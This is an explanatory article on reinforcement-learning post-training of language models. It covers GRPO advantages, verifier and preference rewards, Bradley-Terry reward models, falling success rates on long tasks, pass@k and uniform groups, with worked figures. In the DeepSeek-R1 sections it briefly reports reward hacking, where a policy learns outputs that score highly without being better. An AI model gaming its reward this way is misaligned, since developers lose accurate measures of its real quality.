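# Sparse Rewards and the Cost of Human Preference Labels in Training Language Models

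## How language models are trained on rewards and preferences

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such a model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern.

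Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It usually begins with training the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a program that checks whether a task was solved, or it can be based on judgements about which of two answers is better. These two signals fail in different ways, which causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

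Training on human preferences came first. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments from a person's choices between short segments of behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Shao and colleagues introduced the update rule GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used it with automatic checks to train a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

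### Policy, rollout and update

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, which gives a probability to each possible next token. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and an action as the choice of the next token. In their description, each action only adds the chosen token to the text.

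A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. Training depends on variation between rollouts, which arises because the policy draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Ten rollouts on the same prompt will usually differ, and some may succeed where others fail.

One update then goes as follows. The policy samples some rollouts. A scoring procedure gives each of them a reward. The algorithm makes the tokens of good rollouts likelier and those of bad rollouts less likely, by changing the parameters in proportion to this product, summed over the sampled tokens:

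change in parameters ∝ A × gradient of log(probability of the token)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes that token more probable in that context. The advantage, A, measures how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. The update moves the parameters along the gradient if A is positive and against it if A is negative, and its size depends on the magnitude of A. This is the policy gradient, and the algorithms in current use build on it.

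The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to supply a correct solution for the policy to copy. However, the policy can only become more like something it has already produced. The simplest versions also give every token of a rollout the same advantage, so if a 2,000-token solution contains a blunder but still ends in the right answer, the update reinforces the blunder along with everything else. Working out which steps caused the success or failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

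Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward expected on a given prompt, turns failures into negative evidence. If success earned 1 and failure 0, and the algorithm multiplied the gradient by the raw reward, failures would change nothing and a success on an easy prompt would count as much as one on a hard prompt. Lambert notes that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces its variance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a separate value network that predicts future reward at each token. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

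### The advantage in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the extra network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt and compares each with the group's own average. As *DeepSeekMath* defines it for rewards given at the end of a rollout,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token of the rollout receives that number.

Suppose a model produces 8 rollouts for a mathematics problem, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the seven wrong ones get 0. The group mean is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation, dividing by 8 rather than 7, is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the push towards the correct rollout is as large as the seven pushes away from the wrong ones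 combined.

If four of the eight rollouts were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. If seven were correct, each would have an advantage of +0.38, and the one incorrect rollout would have −2.65. The rarer outcome always has the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

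People disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Without the division, the lone success in the first case would have an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, while a success in the evenly split group would have 0.5 instead of 1. The division therefore roughly triples the advantage in the lopsided group but only doubles it in the balanced one. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and reports a proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the term. He also points out that dropping it has a drawback, because a prompt with only one correct attempt may be the one the policy can learn most from.

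The group size, or number of rollouts per question, was 64 in the DeepSeekMath run and 16 in the DeepSeek-R1 run. Each training step of the DeepSeek-R1 run used 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts.

Two restraints keep updates from changing the policy too much. The first, clipping, limits how far one batch of rollouts can move any token's probability. With a 20 per cent limit, for instance, if a token in a good rollout had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, clipping stops the batch from raising that probability further once it passes 0.12. The second is a penalty on the distance between the policy and a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This penalty matters most when the reward imperfectly measures what the developers want. According to Lambert, several recent recipes for reasoning models omit it, partly because a correctness check is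 harder to exploit.

### Rewards from a verifier

A verifier is a program that checks a result automatically. In mathematics, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that code can extract it and compare it with the known answer. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, a rollout that ends in a boxed 77 receives a reward of 1, and any other receives 0. In programming, the verifier runs the submitted code against test cases. A test of a Fibonacci function, for example, might check that it returns 55 for the tenth number. Usually the code must pass every test to receive the reward. This kind of score, given once at the end of the rollout, is called an outcome reward.

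*DeepSeek-R1* contains the best-known demonstration. DeepSeek-AI took a pre-trained model, skipped the imitation stage, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The developer reported this figure itself, and it covers only one model, but it is informative because this stage of training used no human-written solutions or human judgements of quality.

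DeepSeek-AI deliberately left learned reward models out of the reasoning reward because its researchers had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs. In reward hacking, the policy drifts towards outputs that score highly without being better. An answer check leaves much less room for this, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result. It also scores only that result, so faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer of 77 still earns the full reward.

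A more serious weakness is that even a perfectly accurate verifier cannot help a policy whose attempts all fail. Clay and colleagues tested this by training small models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only when the whole quotation appeared. Models that had first practised the quotation soon produced it reliably. Models in which the researchers had suppressed it never generated it during training, so they received no reward and learned nothing. The task is artificial, which makes the mechanism easier to see.

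### Rewards from preference labels

Most of what people ask of a language model has no single correct answer to check against. No test suite can determine whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation is clear. For such tasks, developers collect preference labels, each a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. This works because, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, a label only compares the two answers, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

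A training run needs scores for many thousands of new answers that no labeller has seen. The labels therefore go into training a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

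P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.73, the model predicts that a labeller would choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it, and a single score cannot be read as a grade.

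Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The loss on each label is −log of the probability given to the chosen answer. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if a labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, and picking B also leads to a much stronger correction. The formula allows for some disagreement because it treats each choice as a noisy reflection of a difference in quality.

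Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these methods in a sequence established by InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the language model on about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using the reward model's scores of its answers as the reward.

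Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, honest and harmless. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result does not merely reflect the habits of those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, not to human values in general.

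### How the two signals divide the work

A verifier is reliable where it applies, but it gives no useful training signal when every attempt fails. A reward model can rank any set of answers, even if none are good, but it is trained on labels that cost money and are sometimes wrong.

In GRPO, if four attempts at a hard proof all fail the check, their rewards are all 0, and so are their advantages. By contrast, if a reward model scores four drafts of a letter at 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, their advantages are about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so every draft contributes to the update. But dividing by the standard deviation also turns small differences in score into large ones, even when those differences are only error in the reward model.

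Developers therefore use verified rewards mainly to train reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming, and preference-based rewards mainly to train helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone and style. The division is not strict. In *DeepSeekMath*, for instance, the scores came from a learned reward model, but that model was trained on labels generated by an answer check rather than on human preferences.

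DeepSeek-AI used both kinds of reward in the second stage of reinforcement learning for the finished *DeepSeek-R1* model. Reasoning prompts still had rule-based rewards, while two reward models scored answers to general prompts. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model instead of humans, and the safety model was trained on answers labeled safe or unsafe. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

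Training recipes have since become more elaborate. Lambert describes several models of 2026, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, whose developers train separate specialist models in different domains and then distil their skills into one final model. He still counts preference training and training on verified rewards as standard parts of post-training. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish full details, so it is harder to establish how much of each they use. The balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models is also unknown.

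## Why successful attempts are rare on long tasks

A verifier can only reward successes that the policy produces, and on long tasks there may be almost none. The success rate on a prompt, which is the probability that one rollout succeeds, tends to fall as the horizon grows. The horizon is the number of dependent steps a task needs before its outcome is known. To fix a fault in a large program, for example, a model may have to find the right file, work out what the code does, change it and repair whatever the change broke, and the tests pass or fail only at the end.

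The simplest model of this decline assumes that a task has n steps, that all of them are necessary, and that the policy gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of getting the first two right is then p × p, and the chance of getting them all right is

success rate = p^n

With p = 0.99, the policy completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, a 500-step task 0.7 per cent, and a 1,000-step task 0.004 per cent, or about once in 23,000 rollouts. At DeepSeek-R1's 512 rollouts per training step, a policy practising only 1,000-step tasks would succeed about once every 45 training steps.

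*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). For s = 0.5, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

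Success is rarest when only one sequence of actions works and the policy has no information about which one. Liao (2026) simulated tasks of this kind, with no feedback along the way, in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*. If there are |A| possible actions at each of L steps, a policy choosing at random succeeds with probability |A|^−L, which is the p^n formula with p = 1/|A|. Four actions and 20 steps give one success in about 1.1 trillion attempts. If landmarks divide the task into four stretches of five steps, and the policy can practise each stretch separately, each takes 1,024 attempts on average, or about 4,100 in all. In Liao's simulations, too, the number of attempts with landmarks depended mainly on the longest stretch between them, not on the length of the whole task. A pre-trained language model starts with a much higher chance of success than a random policy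 because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible actions.

### Unequal steps, linked errors and repairs

Real tasks mix trivial steps with hard ones. Suppose that 99 steps out of 100 each succeed with probability 0.999 and the last with probability 0.1. The average per step is 0.99, but the whole task succeeds with probability 0.999^99 × 0.1, or about 9 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if every step had a probability of 0.99. Perfecting the 99 easy steps would raise the success rate only to 10 per cent, while raising the hard step to 0.99 would bring it to about 90 per cent.

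Steps also affect one another. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50 per cent until turn 69.

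The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Errors made further errors more likely, so the success rate fell faster than it would have if p were constant. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

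In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as possible in a single turn while staying at least 80 per cent accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. These 2025 models were following a plan given in the prompt, so the figures are a poor guide to open-ended work.

The most important assumption is that a single error ruins the attempt. Suppose instead that the policy checks every step, notices 90 per cent of its errors and redoes each of those steps once. With p = 0.99, the chance of getting a step right rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989. The success rates for 100, 500 and 1,000 steps become about 90, 58 and 34 per cent. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but at roughly a ninth of the rate.

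The chance of success no longer falls exponentially with task length if the policy can repair an error many steps after making it. Suppose that at each step it goes off track with probability 0.01 and, once off track, gets back with probability 0.2. The chance of being on track then settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, however long the task is. Starting again also helps if there is a reliable test for failure. Five independent attempts at a task with a 37 per cent success rate produce at least one success about 90 per cent of the time. However, some errors are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and checks can fail. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting models to verify their own answers did not completely remove the effect of past mistakes.

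Checking and backtracking also take up tokens, and long rollouts can be rare whether or not they succeed. If every token has at least a probability ε of ending the answer, the chance of an answer exactly L tokens long is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1). With ε = 0.001, that is under 0.7 per cent for 5,000 tokens. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, proved a bound of this form and argued that the rarity of long answers keeps models from exploring enough. The bound may be very loose for a model that almost never stops in mid-argument. Their training runs are more persuasive, because under GRPO a small Qwen3 model's answers stopped getting longer at the same time as its accuracy levelled off. When they penalised short wrong answers and repetition, average scores rose by 4.4 per cent on tasks like those in training and by 2.7 per cent on others.

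### Half-lives of AI agents

The research organisation METR has measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer, using more realistic work. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and their length is the time they take a person. For each AI agent (a language model that can act through tools such as a command line), METR estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

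Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of that working time. This is the p^n model with minutes as steps. METR's 50 per cent point is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The model also predicts that the task length for 80 per cent success is 0.32 times the length for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours.

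In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how this risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as those an agent completes half the time, a constant risk gives a success rate of 0.1 per cent, while k = 0.6 gives about 6 per cent.

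A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve as an agent that becomes safer once it has got through the early part of a task, even if the risk within each task never changed. Suppose half the tasks have a step accuracy of 0.999 and half 0.95. The average success rate is 46 per cent at 100 steps and 41 per cent at 200. If all tasks had the same constant risk, the rate at 200 steps would be 46 per cent squared, or only 21 per cent. The risk seems to fall because nearly all the tasks still succeeding at 200 steps are easy ones.

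In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that no curve of this type can rule out a constant or even a rising risk within each task, and used repeated runs of the same tasks to learn more. If the risk is constant within every task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. The matching length is more than double if the risk falls during the task and less than double if it rises.

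Zhao found no model for which the matching length was reliably more than double. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, it was reliably less, which suggests that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. This result is fragile because it disappeared in the later release when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. It also depends on the assumption that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. The p^n model therefore remains a reasonable first guess for a single task, but nobody has established the shape of the decline.

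How successes are spread across tasks also matters for training. An average success rate of 6 per cent could mean that the policy solves every task 6 per cent of the time, or that it always solves a few tasks and never solves the rest. METR's data are closer to the second pattern. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. GRPO compares a group of runs on the same task, so it gets little training signal from a policy whose runs usually all succeed or all fail.

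### Correct answers that the scorer misses

A policy may also score near zero because the scorer rejects its correct answers. Fu (2026), in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, sampled eight answers to each of 52,964 visual mathematics problems from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that processes both images and text. The scorer meant for training accepted only answers in the format "Answer: X" and marked 3.5 per cent correct. When Fu rescored the same outputs by meaning, 43.4 per cent were correct, so more than nine in ten correct answers would have received no reward in training.

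Fu drew the training set from problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts when answers were scored by meaning. Selecting hard problems with the strict scorer would have produced a collection of formatting failures. On the problems selected by meaning, the model gave the right answer 3.6 per cent of the time. In a log of rewards, this looks the same as the 3.5 per cent that the strict scorer gave on the full set, but the remedies are different. A clearer prompt or some practice with the format might fix the formatting failures, while the hard problems require the model to get better at mathematics.

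Scoring errors can also distort comparisons between training methods. Fu found that an automatic answer extractor had lowered some methods' scores by up to 30 percentage points more than others', enough to reverse their ranking. The easiest safeguard is to read a sample of the outputs that scored zero before concluding that a task is too hard.

### Telling rare from absent

Even with an accurate scorer, a few failures prove little. A policy with a 31 per cent success rate will fail eight times in a row about one time in 20. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. For a single prompt with success rate p and independent rollouts,

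pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1 per cent, pass@100 is 63 per cent and pass@256 is 92 per cent. Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing more than k rollouts and calculating the share of all possible sets of k that include a success. With one success in ten rollouts, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 per cent.

Policies with the same pass@1, averaged over many prompts, can have very different pass@k at larger k. A policy that solves every problem 10 per cent of the time has a pass@100 of almost 100 per cent. If a policy instead always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@100 is still 10 per cent.

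Rare and absent abilities differ only in degree, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small, and could in principle produce any text. After k straight failures, success rates above roughly 3/k are implausible at 95 per cent confidence, so after 1,024 failures the rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. In practice, an ability is absent if its success rate is too low for a success to appear in any feasible number of rollouts.

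### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training on verified rewards mainly makes a model more likely to produce what the base model already can. They compared pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

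Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

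The trained models might also do worse at large k because their answers vary less. When the researchers increased the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

The argument from perplexity is weaker. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own likelier solutions. But an average can hide a few crucial tokens. Suppose a 2,000-token solution contains 20 crucial tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1 per cent each, and 1,980 routine tokens at 90 per cent each. Its perplexity is about 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token were routine, yet the chance of sampling all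 20 crucial tokens is 1 in 10^40.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues uses the p^n formula. If a task needs 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and its pass@1,024 is only about 0.1 per cent. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the whole task 36 per cent of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, the trained model can do something new.

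Yue and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that even random tokens would reach a solution if k were extremely large, but stressed that their base models succeeded at practical values of k. That is a fair defence of their results on the benchmarks they used, but it does not show that their conclusion holds for tasks a base model would solve once in a million attempts.

A policy that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never earn an outcome reward, so training on the full task cannot improve the steps. The policy would have to learn them on other tasks, such as five-step ones, which it would complete once in 32 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, a planned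 order of tasks that usually runs from easier to harder.

Later experiments also fit both views. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps of their addition task in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, built from V3 with reinforcement learning, could complete over 100. But R1 also writes out its reasoning, which helps models without that training too. In Fu's experiment, plain GRPO raised accuracy from near zero to 41 per cent on 800 hard problems kept out of training. That is a large practical gain, but the model had already occasionally solved similar problems.

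Reinforcement learning helps least when the model almost never produces a necessary step, as with the film quotation that Clay and colleagues suppressed. Improving the other steps does not help in that case, and the model has to learn the missing one from an outside source. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, here training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they tested.

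## How a reward that is usually zero slows learning

A policy that succeeds occasionally can still learn from outcome rewards, but it may learn very slowly. Many groups of rollouts don't include both successes and failures to compare. The other groups may include so few successes that the update depends mostly on luck. Each reward also applies to the whole rollout, regardless of which steps earned it. All three problems are called sparse reward, but they have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

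### Groups with no contrast

GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group, one in which every rollout received the same reward. If a group has G independent rollouts that each succeed with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. So

chance of a uniform group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a group has G = 8 answers and each has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, the chance that all eight get the same reward is 2 × 0.5^8, or 0.8 per cent. At p = 0.01 it is 92 per cent, almost entirely because all eight answers fail. On a harder task with p = 0.001, it is 98 per cent even if the group is doubled to 16.

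| Success rate | Uniform groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the policy solves 99 per cent of the time produces as many uniform groups as one it solves 1 per cent of the time. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that useful prompts can therefore run short during training even though the policy is improving. The policy learns to solve the easier prompts almost every time but still fails the hardest ones almost every time.

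When successes are very rare, nearly every success falls in a different group, so the number of useful groups is about equal to the number of successes, however the developers divide up the rollouts. With DeepSeek-R1's 32 groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a training step would contain an average of 0.5 useful groups, and 60 per cent of steps would contain none. Dynamic sampling drops uniform groups from the update, but the policy still has to generate them.

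PPO partly avoids this problem because its baseline comes from a value network rather than from the group. If that network predicts a reward above zero, eight failures all get negative advantages. But if the policy never succeeds, the network learns to predict zero reward, and the advantages become zero too.

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured how often groups were uniform. They used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 200 problems from MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, with four rollouts per group and a reward of 1 or 0. Over the course of training, 83 per cent of rollouts received zero, but the share of the data that produced no update was the 74 per cent of groups that were uniform.

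If every rollout had had the same 17 per cent chance of success, only 48 per cent of the groups would have been uniform. The higher observed share suggests that the success rate varied a lot between problems, over time, or both, because such variation always increases the share of uniform groups. For example, if half the problems were impossible and the policy solved the rest 34 per cent of the time, the average would still be 17 per cent, but 60 per cent of the groups would be uniform.

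The MBPP run got almost no reward for about 600 steps, but accuracy on the training problems eventually reached roughly 40 per cent. The 74 per cent figure comes from groups of only four, so it is a poor guide to runs with larger groups. With a constant success rate of 17 per cent, groups of 16 would be uniform only 5 per cent of the time.

A high share of uniform groups can also make a working run look broken. Verma trained a model with 32 billion parameters on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per prompt. On about 70 per cent of steps, both the reward and the training loss were exactly zero. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward on the other steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning. A broken run can also look as if it is working, because a penalty on distance from a reference model can keep the loss changing when the reward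 contributes nothing. Verma therefore recommends recording the share of uniform groups, separately for those that all failed and those that all succeeded.

### Few successes and noisy updates

When successes are rare, even groups that contain a success give an unreliable update. Each update uses a limited sample of rollouts to estimate how the parameters should change. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the update varies by chance between samples.

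Consider a single rollout with a raw reward of 1 or 0, and one direction in which the parameters could move. Let x be the gradient of the rollout's log-probability in that direction. The rollout contributes x to the update if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Let m be the average of x among successful rollouts, and v the average of x². Since only a fraction p of rollouts succeed,

average contribution = p × m

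variance = p × v − p² × m²

When p is small, the second term of the variance is negligible, which leaves

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ (p × m) / √(p × v) = √p × m / √v

As the success rate p falls, the signal shrinks in proportion to p, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to √p, so the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to √p. Averaging over N rollouts multiplies the ratio by √N, so the number of rollouts needed to reach a given ratio grows in proportion to 1/p. For example, if the success rate drops by a factor of 100, the ratio drops by a factor of 10, and restoring it takes 100 times as many rollouts.

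When successes are rare, their number varies more from batch to batch relative to the average. If each rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.5, a batch of 512 contains about 256 successes, with a standard deviation of about 11. At p = 0.01 it contains about five, with a standard deviation of about two, so the number of successes behind each update typically varies by nearly half through chance alone.

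Subtracting a baseline makes little difference when successes are rare. The baseline is close to p, the probability of success, so each failure has a weight of only about −p in the update, and the few successes still supply most of the signal and most of the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales up the signal and the noise by the same factor.

If a policy gets each of a task's n steps right with probability q, its success rate is q^n and the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to q^(n/2). At q = 0.99, the signal equals the noise after about 2 rollouts on a 100-step task, 150 on a 500-step task and 23,000 on a 1,000-step task. These figures are optimistic because they assume that all successful rollouts push the parameters in exactly the same direction.

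Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem of this kind in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* for tasks that consist of n intermediate results. With a reward only for reaching all of them, the average update is proportional to n × q^(n−1) and its standard deviation to n × q^((n−2)/2), so the ratio is q^(n/2) up to a constant factor. Under the same assumptions, rewards for intermediate results keep the ratio from falling exponentially as n grows.

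The theorem assumes that the policy reaches each intermediate result with the same probability q once any prerequisites are in place, and that the outcome and gradient at each step are independent of every other step. Real tasks break both assumptions, since steps differ in difficulty and, as Sinha and colleagues found, errors can make further errors more likely. But independence is needed mainly to calculate the success rate from the number of steps. If the true success rate is known, the ratio still scales roughly as its square root.

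Fu and colleagues also tested outcome rewards on GSM-Infinite, a generator of synthetic mathematics problems whose horizon can be set. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters with GRPO on 400 million tokens at each horizon. At a horizon of 8, its success rate rose from 13.4 to 68.4 per cent. At 16 it rose only from 5.6 to 8.4 per cent, and at 24 from 5.6 to 9.1 per cent.

The starting success rates differ by a factor of only 2.4, but this could produce such a gap because improvement compounds. Each rise in the success rate provides more successes for the next update, so a policy with a modest head start can improve quickly while another remains near its starting point. Some of the 5.6 per cent may also have been lucky guesses, since the rate was the same at horizons of 16 and 24, and rewarding a guess does little to teach the steps of a solution.

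### One score for every token

GRPO applies an outcome reward, which carries at most one bit of information, to every token in a rollout. This reinforces mistakes in successful rollouts and discourages correct steps in failed ones. Suppose a problem asks for the total cost of 3 notebooks at £4 each and 2 pens at £1 each, and the policy makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Advantage |
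|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 4 = 12, 2 × 1 = 2, 12 + 2 = 14 | 14 | +1 |
| B | 3 × 4 = 12, 2 × 1 = 2, 12 + 2 = 15 | 15 | −1 |
| C | 3 × 4 = 12, 2 × 1 = 2, 12 × 2 = 24 | 24 | −1 |
| D | 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 2 = 14 | 14 | +1 |

Three attempts start correctly by multiplying 3 by 4. One of them succeeds and two fail, so the advantages for that step add up to −1. Attempt D starts by adding the number of notebooks to their price, which makes no sense, but it happens to end at 14 and gets an advantage of +1. This update therefore makes the wrong first step more likely and the right one less likely.

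Such accidents tend to cancel over many groups. If multiplying leads to the correct answer more often than adding does, it will have the higher advantage on average. The misplaced credit is then noise rather than bias, and the policy can still learn to multiply with enough rollouts. But averaging does not correct a mistake that never affects the answer, such as a false remark that later steps ignore.

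The noise increases as rollouts get longer, because each step's credit depends on the outcomes of all the other steps. Fu and colleagues calculated this effect separately from that of rare success, using a reward equal to the share of intermediate results reached. Under their assumptions, the signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/√n if every token receives the total reward. The ratio does not fall if each turn receives credit only for its own result, in either of the two kinds of task they analysed most closely, one with independent steps and one with steps in a strict sequence.

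*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that giving every step in a rollout the same score harms good steps. If a successful and a failed rollout begin with the same steps, the first makes those steps more likely and the second makes them less likely, so the update may barely reinforce a good opening. If the failed rollout took a different approach, the update makes that whole approach less likely.

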